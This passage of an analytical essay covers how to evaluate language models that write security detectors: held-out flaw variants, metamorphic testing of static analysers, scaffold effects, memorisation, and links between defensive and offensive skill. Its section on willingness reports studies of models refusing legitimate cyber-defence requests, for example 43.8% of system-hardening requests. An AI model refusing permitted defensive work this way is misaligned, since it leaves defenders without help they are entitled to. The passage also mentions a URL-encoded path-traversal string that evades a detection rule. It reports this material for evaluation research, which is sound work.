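Searches of source code have a similar problem because safe code is far more common than faulty code. This is probably why the original BugStone was much less precise on the whole kernel than in the test by Wu and colleagues in which half the functions were faulty.

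### What a stronger evaluation would add

The most useful addition would be held-out variants, meaning other instances of the flaw that neither the model nor the search has seen. *KNighter* already reports at least six patches for a missing check after `devm_kzalloc`. An evaluator could give the model one of them and run the resulting checker on the code from before each of the others.

A good set of variants would also include some that differ more from the original bug. KNighter found CVE-2025-21715 using a patch to a different network driver. Both drivers released the memory for a network device and then used data stored in it. The driver with the original bug used that data to remove memory mappings, while the other used it to switch off a power supply. A rule that depended on the code for memory mappings would have missed the new bug.

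The wolfSSL test would come close to this design if the researchers built the rules only from flaws published before the tested version.

Evaluators also need safe code that resembles the flaw. Wu and colleagues describe three common sources of false alarms in their scans, which could serve as a starting list:

- internal functions that pass only fixed or already checked values to a dangerous operation
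- machine-generated code, such as an encryption component in OpenSSH with about 635 buffer writes, all of which stay within bounds
- code in which a dangerous operation exists but outside data never reaches it

The equivalent would be ordinary requests to the address an attacker targets for web rules, and harmless uses of the same program for log rules. Requests or events unrelated to the attack make the test too easy.

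A third improvement is to add a final test that is not used in the search. QLCoder could still guide the model with the vulnerable and fixed versions, then test the finished query on another project with the same flaw. The share of queries that passed during the search but failed the final test would show how often the model had only learned to satisfy the feedback.

CTI-REALM would need two changes. Chakraborty and colleagues give the agents a collection of Sigma rules, and the evaluators could remove any rule for the program in the task, as Sublime Security's researchers did with their email rules. They could also let the agent develop its query on logs from one network and grade the query on logs from another.

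### Testing with rewritten programs

Finding real variants takes time, so evaluators could also make their own by changing a program in a known way and checking whether the tool's warnings change as they should. This is called metamorphic testing. Zhang, Pei and colleagues (2026), in *Combining LLM and Dynamic Analysis for Universal Testing*, used it to find faults in six established static analysers. Their system, LLM4SAST, has OpenAI's GPT-4o make three kinds of change. If *R* is the set of warnings on the original program and *R*′ the set on the changed one, the correct results are:

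| Change | Correct result | In symbols |
|---|---|---|
| rewrite the code without changing its behaviour | the same warnings | *R*′ = *R* |
| repair the flaw | fewer warnings and no new ones | *R*′ ⊂ *R* |
| add another instance of the flaw | all the old warnings and at least one new one | *R* ⊂ *R*′ |

The paper's formal definition also accepts an unchanged set of warnings after a repair or an added flaw. Read literally, it would let an analyser pass without detecting either change. The paper's algorithm uses the stricter form shown here, which its main example requires.

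That example concerns LockBud, an analyser for the programming language Rust. In the original program, taken from LockBud's tests, a function created a list and returned its address. Rust freed the list when the function ended, so the program then read freed memory, and LockBud correctly warned about this. GPT-4o repaired the program by making the function return shared ownership of the list, which kept the list in memory, but LockBud still gave the warning. The developers confirmed the fault in LockBud within a day and traced it to changes in Rust's tools.

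The model's changes are sometimes wrong, so LLM4SAST compiles each new program and runs it under tools that observe its behaviour, such as Miri, which detects invalid memory use in Rust. These checks cut the number of changed programs from 10,622 to 4,830 and the number of spurious faults from 23 to 12, without losing any real faults. LLM4SAST sorted the remaining programs into 102 groups with similar edits, and the researchers examined one program from each group by hand.

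Zhang and colleagues found 66 faults in the six analysers, three for Java and three for Rust. In 35 cases the analyser missed a flaw, in 17 it raised a false alarm, and in 14 it crashed. Rewrites that kept the program's behaviour exposed 31 of the faults. The rest, more than half, came to light only because the researchers also changed what the programs did, with repairs exposing 19 and added flaws exposing 16. According to the paper's text, developers confirmed or fixed 32 of the faults, but its table lists 36 (24 confirmed and 12 fixed).

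The researchers also report that LLM4SAST found 3.4 times as many faults as Statfier, the existing approach, which uses a fixed list of rewrites. The advantage was smaller on the Java analysers (24 faults to 13) than on the Rust ones (42 to 6). The Java result is the fairer comparison because Statfier originally supported only Java, and Zhang and colleagues wrote the Rust version themselves.

LLM4SAST may miss some analyser faults because it discards any changed program that triggers a new type of warning, on the assumption that the model made a mistake. The analyser could be wrong instead, for example if a harmless rewrite made it report an unrelated flaw.

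Zhang and colleagues' three changes would also expose several of the failures described above, although their study did not test tools written by models. Renaming the class `TarUtils` in DJL would stop QLCoder's query from reporting the path traversal flaw, even though the flaw would still be there. Renaming the method that fixed InLong would trigger a false warning. Adding the flaw to another part of the program would show whether a rule works outside the code that was originally patched. Yi and colleagues did something similar on a small scale when they tested their Linux checker on 114 variations of one loop.

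Evaluators would have to adapt the filter for many of these flaws. Zhang and colleagues' algorithm, as written, accepts a repair only if the original program crashes or otherwise ends abnormally and the repaired one does not. A program with a path traversal flaw usually keeps running normally while it returns a file it should not. To check a repair, the evaluator would have to run the attack against both versions and see whether the file is still accessible in the repaired one.

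To test rules that inspect traffic, evaluators could rewrite the attack instead of the program. RuleForge's rule for the Jira plug-in looks for `../../` in the request. An attacker can write the same characters as `%2e%2e%2f%2e%2e%2f`, which many web servers convert back. The rule would miss this version unless the logging system had already decoded it. Evaluators would need a vulnerable copy of the plug-in to confirm that the rewritten attack still works.

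## What the results show about a model's security abilities

Even a well-designed test can lead to wrong conclusions about a model's abilities. QLCoder's 53.4% is not necessarily a measure of Claude Sonnet 4 itself, and a model that can write a detector for a flaw cannot necessarily attack it. Such conclusions depend on the scaffold, the age of the flaws, the model's safeguards and the model's age, and the five evaluations mostly did not vary these factors.

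### Model or scaffold

The scaffold, the software that gives a model tools, feedback and repeated attempts, can affect a score as much as the choice of model. Researchers separate the two effects by varying either the scaffold or the model while holding the other fixed.

CTI-REALM tested all 16 configurations in the same ReAct agent, in which a model alternates between writing out its reasoning and calling a tool. Apart from chance, the differences in score therefore come from the models and their reasoning settings. Chakraborty and colleagues left other kinds of agent to future work, so the ranking might not hold in a different kind of agent.

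Wang and colleagues made the opposite comparison by running the same coding agents with and without QLCoder. Claude Sonnet 4's higher success rate with QLCoder is therefore evidence about QLCoder's design rather than the model.

Galea Curmi and Wilde (2026), in *How Much Does the Harness Matter, and for Whom?*, varied both the model and the scaffold, which they call a harness. Their agents looked for security flaws in a production program, code-named Conduit, that passes requests to language models. Four models each worked with a minimal prompt and then with a detailed one that included a map of the program's calls and data flows, made with CodeQL. The researchers weighted each finding by severity, from 2 for low to 5 for critical.

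| Model | Change in weighted findings with the detailed prompt and map |
|---|---|
| Gemma-4-31B (small, open-weight) | +86% |
| GLM-5.1 (mid-tier, open-weight) | +36% |
| Composer-2.5 (strong, low-cost) | +20% |
| GPT-5.5 (frontier) | +2% |

Suppose, using invented scores, that the small model scored 50 with the minimal prompt and the frontier model scored 100. The measured gains would raise these scores to 93 and 102. An evaluator who compared the starting scores would report that the frontier model was twice as good, while one who compared the improved scores would report that it was about 10% better. Both would be right about the systems they tested, but neither could say how much better the frontier model is in general.

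The researchers changed the prompt and the map together, so the comparison does not show which of them helped. The comparison was also about finding flaws, and writing tools may work differently. With QLCoder, the two agents with the highest final scores gained the most, while the others gained little or nothing. This may be because any model can read a map in its prompt, but a model has to know what to look up before a language server helps it much.

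Studies outside security also find large scaffold effects. *Coding Agents Have Converged* (2026) analyses published results on SWE-bench, a test of repairing real software. A given model's scores ranged over a median of 15.6 percentage points across scaffolds, compared with 12.0 points for a given scaffold across models. Teams chose to submit these results, so a scaffold's high scores may partly reflect extra tuning by its team.

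*The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) reports a controlled test on 15 simulated retail tasks. Changing only the scaffold moved GPT-4o's score by up to 0.267, or four tasks. ReAct was the worst of the four scaffolds for all three models. CTI-REALM's scores might therefore be higher with another agent, although retail tasks are very different from searching logs.

Scaffold effects may shrink as models improve. *Towards Cybersecurity SuperIntelligence (CSI)* (2026) describes one small model that solved different security challenges under different scaffolds, and considers it plausible that such differences would be smaller in frontier models. GPT-5.5's 2% gain is consistent with this. However, the paper hypothesizes that scaffolds matter more again when tasks are hard enough to challenge the model.

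*Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) finds that rankings of bare models are less reliable than they look when analysts credit the model alone for what it achieves with its scaffold. A claim about a model therefore requires that the model rank similarly under several scaffolds. A claim about a system requires only a test of that system, but it may no longer hold if the model or scaffold changes.

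### Reasoning or memory

The test material may have been in the models' training data. Galea Curmi and Wilde list CVE entries, advisories, fixing commits and the discussions around them as likely training data. When the task is to find a known flaw, a model that has memorized one of these records can repeat it.

This problem affects tool-writing less because the model is given a description of the flaw. However, the model might reproduce a finished tool from its training data. GitHub publishes CodeQL's security queries, volunteers share Nuclei templates, and SigmaHQ contains thousands of rules. A model that reproduces one of these shows good recall, but an engineer could have downloaded the same tool.

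QLCoder had a lower success rate on flaws from 2025 than on older ones, and its average precision fell from 0.68 to 0.56. Wang and colleagues still describe the performance as consistent. Given the size of the two groups, the true success rate on the newer flaws could be anywhere from 27 percentage points lower than on the older ones to 4 points higher.

The mix of flaw types could account for the whole difference. Overall, QLCoder succeeded on 59% of flaws of the six main types and 39% of the others. At those rates, the 2025 group's 23 flaws of the main types and 42 others would give 13.6 + 16.3 = 29.9 successes, and the actual number was 30. Memory could still be a factor, because most of the "other" flaws date from 2025, so QLCoder's low success rate on them could be due to their age as well as their type.

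A cleaner test would leave out the flaws disclosed between January and March 2025, before Claude Sonnet 4's training data ends, and compare the same types of flaw on each side of the cut-off.

Chakraborty and colleagues removed the tools for reading threat reports, partly to check that the agents weren't relying on what they had learned in training. Detection quality fell only slightly, which could mean that the models had learned the attacks in training, but the detailed objectives could explain it equally well. The researchers adapted several of the attacks from Atomic Red Team, a public library of small attack tests, so the models may well have learned the commands that appear in the logs of the new simulations, even though they can't have memorised the logs themselves.

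Flaws that nobody had reported, such as those KNighter and VulGenie found, are the best evidence that the tools do more than repeat old answers. A model could not have remembered these specific flaws, but it could have remembered the general rule, because developers had been fixing unchecked `devm_kzalloc` calls since at least 2017. An engineer who wants to find more of these bugs has no reason to care whether the model recalled the rule or worked it out, but the difference matters for a new kind of flaw, where there are no earlier patches or rules to recall.

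Memory can also make results worse, as when models reproduce outdated CodeQL syntax.

To limit the effect of memorization, Galea Curmi and Wilde used a program whose flaws were not public when they scanned it. They acknowledge that models may still have seen the program's source code. A test of tool-writing can't copy this design exactly because it needs a patch or an advisory. The closest equivalent is to use only flaws disclosed after every tested model's training cut-off.

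### Ability or willingness

A model may be able to write a tool and still refuse. Developers train models to turn down requests that could help an attacker, and requests from defenders often look similar.

In *Defensive Refusal Bias*, Campbell, Kale and colleagues (2026) measured how often models refuse legitimate requests for help with cyber defense. They collected 2,390 such requests from the National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, where student teams protect live systems against professional attackers. Three models from 2024 refused 12.2% of the requests overall: Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 19.5%, GPT-4o 10.2% and Llama 3.3 70B 6.6%.

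"Refusal" here includes outright refusals, advice to consult a professional, and answers too general to act on. The researchers identified all of these by searching for typical phrases. The figures therefore measure how often the students got less help than they asked for.

The rate depended heavily on the task:

| Task | Refused |
|---|---|
| Hardening a system against attack | 43.8% |
| Analysing malware | 34.3% |
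| Assessing vulnerabilities | 22.7% |
| Responding to an incident | 18.9% |
| Analysing logs | 0% |

Writing detection tools was not a separate category. Log rules are probably closest to log analysis, while checkers, queries and scanner templates are more like vulnerability assessment. If refusal rates for tool-writing follow the same pattern, safeguards would lower scores on source-code tasks more than on CTI-REALM.

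The models refused 30.5% of requests that contained words such as "exploit" or "payload", compared with 11.2% of other requests. CVE descriptions and threat reports often use these words. The words may not fully explain the difference, because students probably used them more often in tasks that models refuse anyway.

The models refused more often when a request said that the work was authorised. They refused 21.8% of requests that mentioned the competition or the student's defensive role, and 11.6% of the others. When the researchers removed these statements from the same requests, the rate fell from 21.8% to 13.7%, which is better evidence of an effect because the tasks stayed the same. The study also reports a 50% refusal rate for requests with both an attack-related word and a claim of authorisation, but the published rates imply that there were only about ten such requests, and so about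 five refusals.

Refusals can make a capable model look incompetent. If a model refuses 20% of the tasks and writes a good tool for 60% of the rest, its success rate is 48%. The evaluations in this field are not designed to distinguish refusals from failed attempts. Wang and colleagues sort the failed queries of other coding agents into four groups, none for refusals, so a refusal would presumably count as a query that did not compile. In CTI-REALM, an agent that refused would produce no readable rule and would probably score zero. Some of the Claude models' zeros could be refusals, but readers can't tell from the published scores.

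It is uncertain how often current models refuse such work, because Campbell and colleagues tested only older models and single requests without follow-up. An engineer can rephrase a refused request, but an automated system such as RuleForge may record a failure.

Linder, Segal and colleagues (2026) argue in *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models* that many refusal policies restrict legitimate defenders by banning broad topics. They propose judging the technical content of a user's request by how much it would contribute to an attack, how dangerous that attack would be, how difficult the work is, how much it would help defenders and how often legitimate users need it. A log rule should do well by these criteria, but a scanner template is a harder case because it contains a request that triggers the flaw.

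Some safeguards reduce ability as well as willingness. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) states that the developer removed collections of exploits, malware source code and descriptions of attackers' methods from the model's training data. A model trained without examples of attacks may be worse at recognising them. Turning off its refusals wouldn't restore the missing knowledge.

### Defence or attack

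Evaluators could use tool-writing scores as an early warning of offensive skill if the scores predicted it. A detector has to identify the condition that makes code unsafe and distinguish unsafe code from similar safe code, while an exploit has to reach that condition in a running system and do something useful for the attacker.

Defensive and offensive security abilities may be linked because both can draw on the same material. A patch shows defenders and attackers where the flaw was, and both have to work out why the old code was dangerous. *Asymmetry by Design* (2025) argues that offensive and defensive AI capabilities overlap significantly, because a system that probes a network for weaknesses is useful to the network's owner and to an intruder. Lbath, Suri and colleagues (2026) make a similar point in *SoK* (short for "systematisation of knowledge"), a review of what language models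 can do in vulnerability research. They divide the work into finding flaws, confirming them, patching them and checking the patches, and consider only patching to be mainly defensive.

Their review also describes models that use the same kind of input as KNighter to develop attacks. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview used public patches to write exploits for browser engines within hours. The open-weight model GLM-5.3 developed attacks on six Firefox releases using information that was public when each release came out.

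The argument against a link is that much of the work falls outside this shared part. *ExploitBench* (2026) treats triggering a flaw and turning it into a working exploit as entirely separate skills, the second of which requires detailed knowledge of how the program uses memory. KNighter's checker for `devm_kzalloc` detects an unchecked pointer without that knowledge, and it contains nothing about how to exhaust a particular machine's memory.

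A detector also has to avoid flagging similar safe code. An attacker can ignore this requirement, so a query that reaches the vulnerable code might be enough. When Claude Code had only feedback and none of QLCoder's other tools, most of its queries that reached the vulnerable code also flagged the repaired version.

A low tool-writing score is weak evidence that a model is harmless, because the model may understand the flaw and fail only because it doesn't know CodeQL or the analyser's library. A high score is somewhat more informative, since it is hard to write a good general rule without understanding the flaw, but it doesn't show that the model can deal with a live system.

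The best evidence would be both kinds of score for the same models, and *BountyBench* (2025) comes close to providing it. It tests whether agents can detect, exploit and patch flaws in 25 real systems, using 40 cases for which companies had paid rewards. The agents did well at exploiting and patching but struggled to detect new flaws. However, in the detection task the agents look for flaws themselves rather than write tools to find them.

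To see whether one skill predicts the other, evaluators need to compare how the models rank on the two tests. A difference in average scores would not settle the question. For example, every student in a class may do worse in physics than in history while the same students come top in both.

FORGE covers both attacks and rules, but Shaikh didn't test whether the rules detect attacks. Li and colleagues made a related comparison in their independent test of KNighter, where GPT-5.4 raised far fewer false alarms when it searched the code directly in Codex than when it wrote KNighter's checkers. That suggests skill at finding flaws doesn't automatically carry over to writing checkers, although the scaffolds were very different.

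CTI-REALM would be a convenient starting point for a proper comparison, because researchers could run the same models on a test of offensive skill. Its 16 configurations include only ten different models, so the result would be imprecise. Tool-writing scores and offensive scores could also correlate because newer models are better at everything, so the researchers would have to check whether tool-writing predicts offensive skill any better than an ordinary programming test does.

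### Past or present

The models in these evaluations are now old. KNighter's main results come from o3-mini, RuleForge uses Claude 3.7 Sonnet as its judge, and QLCoder uses Claude Sonnet 4, all released in the first half of 2025. CTI-REALM's original comparison dates from March 2026.

Lbath and colleagues, who work at NIST and two universities, show how much AI systems have improved at the neighbouring tasks since then. They rated systems by how much of a task they completed without human help and by the share of their results that were correct. In early 2024, models mostly carried out individual steps that people had specified. By mid-2025, agents were finding and confirming flaws in real software on their own. As of 7 November 2026, the best systems, including some that use open-weight models, did this with about the accuracy of an expert.

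The top rating for discovery with open-weight models is based on only one model with one scaffold on one program. In Galea Curmi and Wilde's tests of Conduit, 94.5% of the reports from the open-weight model DeepSeek V4 Pro proved true. The review is also a preprint, and AI agents did most of the initial scoring. When two of the researchers first scored 16 categories themselves, they agreed with the agents on the level of autonomy in only ten. They agreed on 15 after they clarified the rules and had the agents rescore everything.

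Writing detection tools is not one of the review's four tasks, so the review's ratings don't apply to it directly, but its standards are still useful for judging the five evaluations. Lbath and colleagues treat benchmark scores only as supporting evidence and give most weight to results on real software. They credit a system with a level of autonomy only if most of what it delivers is correct. KNighter's reports after triage would meet that condition, since 61 of the 90 were real bugs. BugStone-E2E's findings from inspection alone probably wouldn't, because the runtime stage rejected 52% of those it examined.

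The evidence is mixed on whether models that get better at finding flaws also get better at writing tools. Newer systems have scored somewhat higher on CTI-REALM, but KNighter did no better with GPT-5.4 than with o3-mini, so a better model doesn't guarantee better tools when the scaffold stays the same. The old scores are poor estimates of what current models can do, and the size of the error probably varies by kind of tool.

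Lbath and colleagues also review models that help to detect intrusions, and grade the evidence for them as weak. One supplier reports that 80% of its system's alerts were correct over 120 days. In a separate study, models that sorted alerts missed at least 40.4% of those caused by attacks in one scenario. These models read alerts themselves instead of writing rules, but the results show that the evidence on detecting attacks hasn't yet caught up with models' rapid progress at finding flaws.

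### Developers' and governments' assessments

Developers test a model's cyber capabilities before release, mainly to find out whether it could help attackers. The *Beam Model Technical Report* uses 50 challenges from the security company Irregular, 40 on individual offensive skills and 10 on longer attacks. It concludes that the model's offensive ability is "competent but clearly bounded". The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) assesses a model under Meta's safety framework, using knowledge tests and capture-the-flag challenges, in which the model must find and exploit a flaw. According to the report, these tests don't cover all cyber capabilities.

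Neither kind of challenge requires a detection tool, so a model could solve them all without writing a rule that ignores harmless traffic. Knowledge tests are not a good substitute either. Chakraborty and colleagues cite earlier work in which models that scored 70% on security knowledge managed only 20% to 40% on multi-step attack scenarios.

Government evaluations appear to have a similar focus. In their comparison with earlier work, Lbath and colleagues list both the developers' risk thresholds and the government evaluations as covering finding and confirming flaws, but not patching them. Their comparison has no category for tool-writing, so it doesn't rule out that an agency has tested it.

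Official tests may also measure a model's ability without showing whether it would refuse the task. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) describes an assessment published in July 2026 by the UK's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which compared the open-weight model Kimi K3 with leading closed models. The evaluators had turned off the closed models' safeguards to measure their maximum capability. This is reasonable for estimating the worst an attacker could do, but a defender has to use the model as the developer supplies it.

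Tool-writing scores would be most useful for estimating how much a model helps defenders, which developers need to know if they weigh benefits against risks as Linder and colleagues propose. To estimate this, evaluators should leave the model's safeguards on and count refusals separately. A second run with the safeguards off would show how much they reduce the benefit.
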